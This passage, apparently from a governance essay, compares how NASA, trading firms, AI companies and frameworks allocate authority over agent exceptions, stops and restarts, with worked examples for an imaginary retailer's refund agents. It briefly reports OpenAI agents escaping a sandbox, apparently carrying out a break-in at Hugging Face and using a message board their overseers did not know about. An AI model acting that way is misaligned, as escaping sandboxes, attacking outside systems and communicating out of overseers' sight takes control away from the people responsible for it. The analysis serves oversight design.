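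The second step is the most useful for the retailer. If the payments team and the central safety team set the $500 confirmation rule together, a product team could not bypass one by asking the other. The fourth step makes it harder to hide a waiver at a low level, where the people who grant it may see the applicants every day.

For local requirements at one NASA centre, NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021) lists at least three engineering officials who must approve a waiver, and two more from safety if it affects safety. Each signatory may check the waiver independently or rely on the others to have done so. NASA's software rules use a simpler record, in which technical authorities sign in the same table that lists the requirements. Anyone who looks up a rule can see who agreed to relax it, which was hard to find out from the shuttle's waiver database.

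### Whether safety belongs to the people doing the work

In October 2003 Major General Barry, a member of the Columbia board, presented its findings to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the US government's nuclear weapons sites. Eggenberger, the safety board's vice chairman, disliked having an authority "off to the side". He thought a project needs a strong engineering organisation of its own, with responsibility for safety running up and down the line of command. He feared that if a separate body had to approve every waiver, the project's engineers would send it everything and stop doing the hard thinking themselves. He also thought the person at the top had to be able to say yes or no in order to be in charge.

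Barry replied that safety remained everyone's responsibility, and that a programme manager could not hand all of it to the new authority. Most daily decisions would not need a waiver. For those that did, the board had found that NASA relied on slides when it needed proper technical analysis, particularly of the foam. The programme would have to do that analysis to convince somebody outside it. He admitted that the board had told NASA what to do but not how, and that changing the culture would take years and leadership from the top.

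Barry's argument about waivers is stronger, because Columbia's managers were already responsible for safety in the way Eggenberger wanted, and they accepted poor reasoning about foam. But Eggenberger was right about how such a body can go wrong, as the record of software change boards suggests. Griffin's redesign partly adopted Eggenberger's position by returning the authority to engineering departments and making the administrator the person who could say yes or no.

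To reduce Eggenberger's risk, the retailer should require the refund team to write the safety case for any exception it requests, including what could go wrong and how the team would notice. The central safety team should return requests that lack a safety case rather than write one itself. If it wrote the case, it would soon be defending its own work, and the refund team would come to treat safety as someone else's job.

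### Starliner: authority that people felt was ignored

Starliner's first crewed flight tested NASA's redesigned system. The capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, and five of its thrusters failed on the approach. The crew docked after recovering four of them. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts could go home in the capsule. In September it brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

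In February 2026 NASA published an investigation into the Starliner flight. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes its passage on authority. According to that passage, the technical authorities, among others, felt that the leaders of the Commercial Crew programme undervalued or ignored their input. It took a "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. Some people thought the leaders had made up their minds early, perhaps because several had worked on the shuttle, where astronauts often had no other way home, whereas Starliner's crew could wait at the space station.

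The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some staff also felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same mistake 21 years before the flight. Gizmodo reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, told Ars Technica that NASA should have treated Starliner as unfit to carry the crew until it knew the failures would not recur. Instead, many of those involved were trying to prove it safe.

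NASA had a formal route for dissent, but nobody seems to have used it that summer. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said there was nothing yet to dissent from. The Space Review quotes him as saying that the question was whether people had enough data, and that most wanted more work. Any right of appeal is weakened if a programme can lean toward an answer for weeks without formally proposing it, because its opponents have nothing to appeal against. The retailer could let people appeal against a delay or a refusal to collect evidence, as well as against a decision.

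NASA also never declared the thruster failures a mishap or a serious close call while the crew was in orbit. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that such a declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Precourt said that without the declaration, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to decide what was an anomaly. If the refund agent pays a customer twice, its own team should not be the only team that can declare an incident.

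The investigation's organisational findings relied on 66 interviews, and people may remember a bitter dispute differently. One interviewee recalled "yelling in meetings", whereas Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew programme, had described a tense technical discussion in 2024. The result also counts in the system's favour, because people outside the programme got the extra analysis and NASA chose the more cautious way home. On Columbia, the engineers who wanted more evidence never got it. I think technical authority probably helped on Starliner, but only once somebody more senior backed it.

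The separate line of command had helped less before the launch. NASA accepted the risk of thruster failures without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat, even though some had failed on both earlier test flights. Jared Isaacman, the current administrator, said in NASA's statement that the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. A separate line of command cannot fully protect engineers from the pressure of a goal that the whole agency shares. OpenAI's safety staff, similarly, could not ignore the company's launch dates.

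Another root cause was NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the programme, which left it with too little data about Boeing's capsule. A technical authority with the power to refuse a waiver may still know too little to judge when it should. The safety panel's report for 2025 suggests that this problem could get worse. According to SpaceQ, budget cuts are reducing NASA's staff to the lowest number since 1960, while contracts that buy flights as a service make it less clear who is accountable for safety. The retailer would face the same problem if it bought its refund agent from a supplier that refused to show how the agent makes decisions.

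NASA has at least set conditions for resuming crewed Starliner flights. Isaacman said engineers must first understand and correct the technical causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. In June 2026, more than four months after the investigation came out, Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reported that even the next uncrewed flight could be up to a year away.

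### Few launches, millions of refunds

NASA can wait because it makes few such decisions. The shuttle flew 114 missions between 1981 and 2005. The retailer's agents take two million outward actions a day, so individual refunds need automatic limits like those the trading firms use.

NASA's method suits the less frequent decisions about what those limits are and who may depart from them. Suppose an exception to the retailer's safety floor needs five people, as a safety waiver did at that NASA centre, and each person spends two hours on it. If each of the 40 product teams asks for one exception a month, the reviews take 400 hours a month, which is the work of two or three full-time staff.

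Five reviewers would probably be too slow in an emergency such as the warehouse fire. NASA lets an organisation formally delegate its consent, and a similar rule could avoid this delay. The owners of the $500 limit could agree in advance that one on-call member of the central safety team may raise it for a few days.

An exception's end date matters as much as how quickly the request is decided. If the retailer granted all 40 requests each month and none expired, it would have 2,400 exceptions after five years, about three-quarters as many as the shuttle's 3,233 waivers.

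## What laws and published frameworks say about who decides

NASA's rules specify who must agree before anyone waives a technical requirement, and American trading rules specify whose staff may adjust a limit. AI laws and frameworks specify fewer roles. The binding ones mostly cover developers of the most advanced models, and the ones that cover agents like the retailer's are voluntary.

### The EU Code of Practice

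The EU's AI Act puts extra legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, but they may also comply by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties themselves since August 2, 2026.

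The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models, not the systems built on them. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its duties. The retailer would not be one of them just because its refund agent ran on a covered model. The model's developer would be one, and its risk assessment should consider the software in which customers can be expected to use the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might influence expectations outside Europe.

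Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares AI companies' safety policies with the Code, which requires each company to assign four kinds of responsibility. The table shows the Code's standard allocation and how the retailer might copy it.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code | Retailer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
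| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | The head of customer service products and the refund team |
| Support and monitoring | A senior executive who does not run research or products | The head of the central safety team |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | Internal auditors |

The third row matters most for independence. In July, OpenAI reportedly put one executive in charge of both research and safety. Under the standard allocation, that executive could own the risk but could not also be responsible for monitoring it. OpenAI would have to give the monitoring role to someone else in senior management or show that a different arrangement met the Code.

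The Code also addresses some of the weaknesses that the Columbia investigators found at NASA. It requires management to ensure that people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. Such a survey might have shown whether OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers left their colleagues afraid to speak.

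### The three lines

The Code's allocation follows the *three lines* model, which banks and other large companies have long used. The people who run an activity, such as the refund team, are the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second line, such as the central safety team, sets rules, helps the first line follow them and challenges its judgement. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two and report to the board, so the executives whose work they examine cannot suppress the findings.

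Suppose the refund team claims that its agent cannot pay a new bank account. The central safety team tests the claim by asking the agent to pay one. Some months later, auditors check a sample of these claims to see whether the safety team tested them. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags about training environments. The reviewers and the owners of those environments had little reason to look for wrong dismissals, but an auditor would have a reason to look.

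The model does not specify how much power the second line has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can object to a release and be overruled. The Code requires a company to base its decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the systemic risk is acceptable, but it does not give the monitoring executive a veto. A company could therefore follow the Code with a second line that only advises.

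The second line also takes on first-line work when it runs a control itself. If the central safety team sets the payment service's hourly cap on refunds, it is responsible for a badly chosen cap, and the auditors have to examine the cap as they would any product team's work.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The Code requires a company to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

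The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face break-in, a five-day deadline would have started about a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. A company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time, so the deadline works only if companies must also look for incidents. The Code requires this and lists sources to check, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases.

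### American state laws and the White House accord

Laws in California, New York and Illinois together require AI developers to maintain internal controls, undergo audits and report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. Each company chooses those practices, so it could give its safety team a veto or only an advisory role.

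Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. This channel could help employees like the two at OpenAI who warned executives about poor monitoring, because their warning would reach the board as well as the executives in charge of the release date.

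New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers a similar group of large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Like California's law, it deals with frontier models and their most serious dangers, so neither law would require the retailer to name an owner for its refund agent.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of the three lines model, but no court can enforce them. A signatory that let its auditor's contract lapse would risk embarrassment but would not be breaking the law, unlike a broker-dealer that gave up control of its trading limits.

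### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has written guidance for companies like the retailer. Its digital ministry announced the guidance in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the agency responsible revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The guidance applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

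Ordinary law can apply to agent products even where AI laws do not. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The retailer would probably be liable for its agent's promises too. Such a ruling makes the company responsible but does not settle which team should have prevented the promise.

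According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, Singapore's framework divides duties inside the company among leaders, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and also gives users some responsibility. The list doesn't include a central safety team, so the retailer's leaders would have to decide who should look for failures that involve no attacker, such as paying twice for one coat.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revised version, is more specific about what an agent may do without a person. It separates an agent's *action-space*, meaning the tools and permissions it has, from its *autonomy*, meaning how freely it can decide what to do with them. The refund agent could have a small action-space and high autonomy if it can only issue refunds but decides alone which customers get them. It then describes four levels of human involvement:

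- The agent proposes each action, and a person reviews and approves it.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps such as any payment.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

The retailer's $500 confirmation rule fits the third level. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of 8,300 reviewers. For the approvals that remain, it recommends tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer never overrules the agent, somebody should add a few bad refunds to the queue to check whether the reviewer catches them.

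IMDA also asks companies to manage changes so that small ones do not have outsized effects. That would apply to the drafting agent that gained a refund tool through another team's change. Under the framework, a company has to make it possible for users to meet their responsibilities. Users should know what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they must check. Meta's engineer, for example, needed to know that the agent could post on the forum as well as analyse the question.

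### The World Economic Forum's two owners

The most detailed proposal on decision rights comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini. It recommends that every agent have a written authorisation for one particular workflow, called an *Agent Capability and Authorization Profile*. An agent used in two workflows would need two profiles. For the refund agent, the process would go roughly like this:

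1. The *deployment owner*, probably the refund team's manager, defines the agent's task and its limits.
2. With risk and compliance staff, the owner sorts its actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. Looking up an order might be permitted, a refund above $500 conditional, and any change to its own permissions prohibited.
3. Engineers connect each limit to a technical control and test that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and reverse its changes where possible.
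4. The deployment owner and a separate *risk owner* both approve the release.
5. An *operations owner* on call supervises the live agent. A new tool, a wider task or an incident triggers another approval.

The second signature gives the risk owner a veto over the release, a power the three lines model does not guarantee. The profile must also list every Model Context Protocol connection and the conditions for revoking it. If the retailer enforced that list in software, the drafting agent could not start issuing refunds until someone updated its profile.

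The playbook tells each organisation to decide for itself whose decision prevails if the operations owner wants to continue and the risk owner wants to stop. The retailer could send the dispute to a senior executive, as NASA does, but it would need a default for the hours before that executive responds.

Under the playbook, when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose one agent may read emails and write tickets, and another may read tickets and issue refunds. They have no permissions in common, so if the first calls the second, the second cannot issue a refund. This blocks refunds requested in an attacker's email, but it also blocks honest requests. To allow the honest ones, the retailer would have to give the email-reading agent permission to issue refunds, which it wanted to avoid.

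The rule also would not prevent the $240 loss on the coat, because the three agents acted separately, each using its own permissions. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that agents that are safe individually can break a company's rules together. Its playbook is based on workshops and interviews with practitioners and includes no results from companies that have used the profile, so nobody yet knows whether the second signature will become as routine as a change board's approval.

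### AWS's council and business units

AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* gives more authority to the business units. AWS sells a platform for running agents, so it has a commercial interest in customers deploying more of them. AWS proposes a central council that keeps a register of all agents, sets minimum safety rules and controls a company-wide kill switch. Each business unit appoints a lead who sits on the council and is accountable for the unit's compliance. The units build and run their own agents and respond first to incidents that stay within the unit.

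An agent needs central review if it can change data outside its own unit, or if its failure could affect another unit or anyone outside the company. This rule suits the refund agent better than Microsoft's definition of sensitive uses because it depends on what the agent can affect. It would also require review of the drafting agent once that agent gained the refund tool.

But AWS places every customer-facing agent in its strictest tier, with a person involved in consequential actions. If the retailer counted every refund as consequential, it would need about 208 reviewers a day for this one product. The council would have to define "consequential" more narrowly, and that definition would largely determine which actions involve a person.

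AWS recommends reducing central control as units show they are ready. One sign is at least two quarters without a critical incident, which is weak evidence about rare failures. If a unit has a critical incident once every two years on average, and the incidents occur at random, it still has about a 78% chance of going two quarters without one. Another sign is that the company has registered more than 90% of its agents. A company with 40 agents could meet that threshold with three unregistered, and the council probably knows least about those three.

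AWS's strongest argument is that if central approval is slow, teams will build agents without telling anyone, so the approved route has to be the faster one. A team that gets ready-made logging and access controls from a shared platform has a reason to register its agent even if nobody forces it to.

### Iyer's owners for each risk

Iyer (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that companies usually assign an owner to each piece of software, but many agent failures happen between the pieces. Iyer identifies five places where failures occur and proposes an owner, a trigger and a power to contain the damage for each.

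| Where the failure occurs | Owner | Trigger | Power to contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | The tool's owner | The tool does something different from its description | Disable the tool or go back to a fixed version |
| A chain of actions | The agent's owner | The chain has an effect outside the agent's task | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
| The boundary between two teams | Someone both teams name | The data passing between them changes in an unusual way | Roll back both sides and correct what the receiving team did |
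| The model | The model's owner | Its behaviour or quality drifts | Return to an earlier version |
| A change nobody announced | An owner for such changes | Software detects an altered model, prompt or tool | Freeze further changes |

The third row comes closest to the case of the coat. By the time the refund team fixes a faulty agent, the loyalty agent may already have granted credit based on its mistakes, and the fix does not cancel that credit. Iyer would give someone the authority to correct both. But 40 products have 780 possible pairs, so the retailer could name owners only for the boundaries that agents actually use, which it would first have to find.

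Iyer's evaluation describes three imaginary kinds of team and scores how well each could detect, contain and escalate a set of failures. It rates each ability from 0 to 2 and counts a total of 2 or less out of 6 as low. The team running autonomous agents had five low scores out of 15, while the conventional team and the mixed team had none. Adding owners for tools, chains of actions and boundaries to the agent team removed all five low scores.

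This result follows largely from the setup, because Iyer assumed that teams running agents lack those three owners. Iyer acknowledges this and shows that the main finding fails without the assumption. To support it, Iyer cites public incidents, including the Air Canada case, and a survey of three engineering managers. The managers recognised the failures and categories in 90 of 94 ratings, which suggests the problems are familiar but can't show how common they are. Two of the three wanted the proposed fix for boundaries between teams but did not expect it to happen.

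### Exceptions and restarts

These texts mostly cover the decision to let a model or agent start. They have much less on who may depart from a rule for a few days, or who may restart something that has gone wrong. The table gives the nearest provision in each of five texts.

| Text | Departing from a rule | Restarting after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company records and explains changes to its framework | The company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again |
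| California's law | The company publishes and justifies material changes to its framework within 30 days | No named role |
| World Economic Forum | Risk owner approves any wider authority, based on new evidence | An incident triggers a new approval by risk staff and the deployment owner |
| AWS | Council sets security rules that units cannot negotiate | Council holds the kill switch, but no restart rule |
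| Iyer | No named role | Owners can stop or roll back, but no restart role |

IMDA recommends that companies allocate responsibilities clearly, but its framework does not seem to assign either decision to a particular role.

Changing a rule is different from granting an exception to it. After the warehouse fire, the retailer wanted to raise one limit for 3,000 orders and 72 hours. Under the EU Code or California's law, a developer could rewrite its framework to permit something similar, but the new rule would apply to everyone until somebody changed it back. The World Economic Forum's process would work better because the risk owner could approve a higher limit for the refund agent alone, though the retailer would still have to add an end date.

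Under AWS's non-negotiable rules, the refund team must either make 3,000 customers wait or find a way around the limit, such as splitting each refund into payments below $500. Like slow approval, a rule with no legitimate way to get an exception could drive teams to work in secret.

If nobody has assigned restart authority, it will probably fall to whoever can operate the switch or whoever runs the stopped work. Under the EU Code, the executives who own the risk also manage the response to serious incidents, even though they have the most to lose from a delay. The Code usefully requires a new risk assessment if the risk is unacceptable, but it does not require the monitoring executive to agree that the assessment is good enough.

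When OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board. The Code calls for a root-cause analysis of an incident, but not in the first report to the AI Office. The company can supply it up to 60 days after resolving the incident, when it may already have been running the model again for two months.

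## A division of authority that the cases support, worked through

The table shows who had authority over the four decisions in eight cases, whether a technical control enforced those decisions, and what failed. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows describe research and training, not customer products. "Not public" means the company has not named a role, though it may have one.

| Case | What actions mean | Rules for everyone | Exceptions | Stopping and restarting | Technical control | What failed |
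|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Product teams, by answering set questions | Office of Responsible AI | Not public | Not public | Software assigns requirements, but Microsoft describes no block on release | A test in India reportedly lacked the joint board's approval |
| Meta | Product teams, by answering set questions | Central risk staff | Not public | Not public | Software applies the rules and scans code | An agent's wrong advice led to a two-hour data exposure |
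| OpenAI, research tests | On-call staff, in practice | Leadership, with the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Not public | On-call staff advised, but the final say is not public | A sandbox that agents escaped; tools to halt tests company-wide were still in development in August | A run continued after an alert, and tests restarted too soon |
| Anthropic, training | Owners of each environment | Central teams, through one specification | Reviewers, in effect, by dismissing flags | Not public | Automated checks and recertification | Reviewers dismissed correct flags |
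| Knight Capital | Engineers, with no written rule on old code | The firm, as the law required | Not public | No clear guidance | A limit that could not block orders | A loss of over $460 million in 45 minutes |
| Citigroup | Trading desks | Different limits in different offices | Traders, by overriding warnings | The trader cancelled; a covering desk could restart | Hard limits on single orders but not on London baskets | $1.4 billion of mistaken sales |
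| NASA before 2003 | Shuttle programme | Shuttle programme | Shuttle programme | Shuttle programme | None; managers used judgement | Managers treated foam strikes as routine |
| NASA, Starliner | Programme and technical authorities | Technical authorities | Technical authorities | Programme, with appeal to the administrator | None; managers used judgement | Technical staff felt ignored |

### Where the cases agree

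Limits worked best when software applied them to the action itself, without anyone having to pay attention. Citigroup's hard limits still applied after its trader dismissed every warning, but Knight's $2 million limit didn't block any orders. The SEC also found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. This simple arithmetic check could have caught the fault before anyone understood it.

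The cases also suggest that a team should not judge its own exceptions. The shuttle programme waived its own requirements thousands of times, and Citigroup's traders changed limits that a separate council was supposed to control. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, in a report by the aviation journalist Warwick.

Most of the gaps in the table are in the columns for exceptions and for stopping and restarting. The AI companies have published much more about who writes their rules than about who may set a rule aside or let stopped work resume.

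### Independent or embedded safety staff

The cases conflict on where safety staff should work. The engineers who worried about Columbia and the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives lacked the power to make managers act, which is a reason to make the safety team independent. But OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an alert in June, which is a reason to have specialists work with the people running a test.

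The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found both kinds of weakness at NASA. At Kennedy Space Center, quality-assurance staff worked inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight, and the board worried that they would become too familiar with the work they were checking. Shuttle safety staff more generally lacked the means to do detailed independent analysis, so they could either approve the engineers' work without really testing it or argue in a meeting against people who almost always had more information.

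A company can have some of both, because people can work in one team and be paid by another. The retailer could place safety specialists inside its product teams while the central safety team pays them and reviews their performance. Ten specialists could cover 40 products, with four each. The refund team's specialist would help it write its tests and safety cases, but a colleague who had not worked on the refund agent would decide whether to grant it an exception. NASA's 2008 rule for engineers with programme duties was similar.

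A specialist who works beside the refund team every day may start to go easy on it. The specialists should therefore move to different products every couple of years, although some of their knowledge of details such as gift cards will be lost with each move. None of the eight cases tests this exact mixture, so the evidence for it is indirect.

### Who decides what at the retailer

The division below is invented for the imaginary retailer. It combines parts that different organisations have used, but there is no evidence yet of how well those parts work together.

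| Decision | Proposes | Decides | Can veto | Can stop the activity | Can restart it | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an action does | Product team | Product lead | Central safety; security, on permissions | Product team, security or incident response | Product lead and central safety together | Compliance |
| What the safety floor requires | Any of the five groups | Head of central safety | Compliance, if a rule would break the law | Incident response | Product lead and central safety together | Compliance |
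| Whether to grant an exception | Product team, with a named risk owner | Central safety | Security, if it helps attackers; compliance, if it is illegal | Any of the five groups | Nobody; the team must apply again | Compliance |
| Whether to stop an agent in an emergency | Anyone, or a monitor | Incident-response lead on call | Nobody | Incident response, or software acting on a preset limit | Product lead and central safety together, once incident response has reported the cause | Compliance |

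Nobody can veto an emergency stop because arguing would only delay it. The incident-response lead handles every such alert, whether or not it looks like an attack. OpenAI said in its account of the Hugging Face incident that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If the retailer split alerts between those categories, each team might assume that the other was handling an alert that didn't clearly fit either.

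If the product lead and central safety disagree, the dispute goes to the chief operating officer, who in this example runs no product and has to answer within a day. Until the officer answers, the rule stays in force, the exception stays refused and the agent stays stopped.

Compliance reports its audits directly to the board's risk committee. According to the SEC, a senior member of each business unit at Knight had to approve the reviews of the controls on that unit. This gave the unit a say in the reviewers' conclusions. The committee should also credit compliance for finding faults rather than for clean audits.

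Software permissions have to match the table. The refund team's accounts should not be able to raise the $500 limit, extend an exception or lift a stop. People can also weaken a control by accident. Anthropic says it is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those agents should have.

The central team's work is manageable because most changes never reach it. Suppose each of the 40 products makes ten changes a month, one of which affects a tool, a permission or the underlying model. The central team would review 40 changes a month, taking 80 hours at two hours each. If it also received 40 requests for exceptions and spent four hours on each, the total would be 240 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs.

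### A routine change

The refund team wants its agent to ask for a photo before refunding damaged goods. An engineer edits the agent's instructions, a colleague reviews the edit, and software reruns several hundred old complaints, including some that once led to double refunds. The software then compares the agent's tools, permissions, limits and model with those listed for it in the company's register of actions. None of these has changed, so the team can go ahead without asking anyone outside the team.

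New instructions can still change how an agent uses its old tools. If the engineer had told the agent to be generous to loyal customers, it might have paid out far more while its register entry stayed the same. The new version therefore handles only 5% of complaints on its first day. If it behaves like the old one, it will issue about 2,500 refunds. Chance would rarely move that figure by more than 100, so a 10% rise, or 250 extra refunds, would be easy to notice. The software would halt the release until the team could explain the rise.

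Giving the agent a store-credit tool would take longer. The software would block the tool until the refund team had described its effects, limits, reversibility and permissions. Central safety would then check the description, for example by asking whether store credit counts toward the limit on refunds.

### The refunds after the warehouse fire

The refund team needs to refund 3,000 expensive orders by the weekend. It asks to go above the $500 limit without a person confirming each refund, and the request leads to this record:

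| Part of the exception | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Rule relaxed | A person must confirm any refund above $500 |
| Temporary limit | $1,500 for each refund |
| Scope | 3,000 listed orders, with refunds only to the card that paid |
| Total cap | $2.7 million, the value of the listed orders |
| Expiry | 72 hours after approval |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service products |
| Signs of trouble | An order that left before the fire, or one that staff had already refunded |
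| Approval | On-call member of central safety |

The refund team writes the safety case. The team expects that some of the listed orders left the warehouse before the fire, so the payment service checks each one against the dispatch records. The exception relaxes only the confirmation rule, and total refunds on an order still cannot exceed the payment.

The on-call member of central safety can approve the request because the owners of the $500 limit agreed in advance to delegate exceptions of up to a week and $3 million. Security confirms that the list of orders came from the warehouse's own system, since an attacker could add names to a list that the team compiled from emails. Central safety judges whether the exception is narrow enough. The head of customer service products accepts the remaining risk, and any losses come out of that division's budget.

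An engineer with 3,000 angry customers waiting might approve almost any request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted a 1988 review that found few formal criteria for approving or rejecting shuttle waivers, and reasoning that seemed biased toward proving the design safe. The retailer should therefore write its criteria before anyone needs an exception. A request would fail if it lacked an end date, a cap or a way to notice harm, however urgent it was.

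After 72 hours the payment service goes back to the old limit, even if everyone has forgotten the exception. If 400 orders still need refunds by then, people can confirm them at two minutes each, or about 13 hours of work. The refund team therefore has little reason to ask for more time.

### Two agents that break a rule together

Suppose the floor also requires a person's confirmation before the retailer gives a customer more than $500 in total for one order. A mail agent answers complaints and may offer up to $300 in each email. A payment agent pays what the mail agent has offered and cannot pay more.

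A customer writes that a new table arrived with a broken leg. The mail agent offers $300 and the payment agent pays it. Two days later the customer writes that the table also scratched the floor, and the agents offer and pay another $300. Each agent has kept to its own invariants, but the customer has received $600 and nobody has confirmed it.

Each team could have tested its own agent thoroughly and still missed this. The shuttle programme had a similar gap. From 2001 it no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, no office or person in the programme's management was responsible for assessing risk above the level of individual sub-systems. At the retailer, central safety is responsible for assessing risk across agents. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft has also moved from reviewing single models and applications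 toward monitoring how agents, tools, data and people interact.

Central safety could require a shared ledger in the payment service. Before the mail agent sends an offer, it has to reserve the amount under the order number. The ledger adds up what the retailer has paid, what it is about to pay and what it has offered. The first offer brings the total to $300, so the email goes out. The second would bring it to $600, so the ledger holds the email until a person confirms it. If the ledger checked only payments, the customer would already have the second offer in writing, and the retailer would probably have to honour it.

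Unpaid offers have to count toward the total. The SEC found that the limits on some of Knight's trading groups didn't include the risk from outstanding orders. If the retailer's ledger left out unpaid offers, the mail agent could send two in the same hour and both would pass the check. Each entry should also identify the agent responsible. On the morning of Knight's losses, staff couldn't quickly tell where the unexplained positions came from, because several sources fed the same account.

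If staff discovered the problem before the ledger existed, incident response could block payments based on emailed offers while both agents continued their other work. The leads of both products and the lead of central safety would have to agree before those payments resumed, since a fix to one agent might depend on how the other behaves.

The ledger can only add up money. Suppose the mail agent tells a caller a customer's address and the payment agent reveals the last four digits of the same customer's card. Together these details might be enough to impersonate the customer, but the ledger would show nothing. To find such combinations, central safety could send invented customers through test versions of all the agents and see what information they could collect.

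### An alert at two in the morning

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor shows that refunds to new bank accounts have tripled in an hour. Thieves may have found a way to redirect refunds, or a bank may have closed and its customers moved their money elsewhere. The incident-response lead on call has to decide how to respond before anyone knows the cause.

Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *L* the loss that stopping the agent would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping it for nothing. If the agent keeps running, the expected loss is *pL*. If the lead stops it, the company wastes *C* only if the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

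(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, or *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*).

Suppose a needless stop costs $50,000 in overtime and apologies to customers. The agent pays out about $167,000 an hour, so if every refund went to thieves until 8 a.m. on Sunday, the retailer would lose about $5 million. The threshold is $50,000 divided by $5.05 million, or about 1%. The lead should stop the agent unless he or she is at least 99% sure the alert is false.

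When the threshold is this low, the lead doesn't need to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, which nobody can do in the middle of the night. The lead can stop by default unless somebody can show that the alert is false. OpenAI now expects much the same of its staff.

A narrower stop lowers the threshold further. If blocking only refunds to new bank accounts costs $5,000 and prevents the same loss, it is worth doing once the probability of that loss reaches about 0.1%. The payment service could apply that block automatically when the monitor sends the alert, and the lead could investigate while the agent kept serving other customers.

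The $5 million is the loss if nobody acts until Sunday morning. Waiting half an hour for more evidence would risk at most about $83,000, so a short investigation before a full stop can be reasonable for refunds. The same delay would be much harder to justify for an agent that might be sending medical details to strangers, because that agent could do most of the harm in the first few minutes.

### When a team bears only part of the cost

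Suppose the refund team's engineer joins the call and is 95% sure that a bank closure explains the alert, which leaves a 5% chance of theft. Letting the payments continue has an expected cost to the whole company of $250,000, compared with $47,500 for a full stop, so the agent should stop.

If the refund team's budget would bear only a tenth of the loss, its *L* is $500,000 and its threshold is $50,000 divided by $550,000, or about 9%. At a 5% probability, the team's expected cost is $25,000 if the agent continues and $47,500 if it stops, so the engineer could report the 5% honestly and still argue for leaving the agent on. Whenever the probability is between 1% and 9%, the team will want to continue even though the company would be better off stopping.

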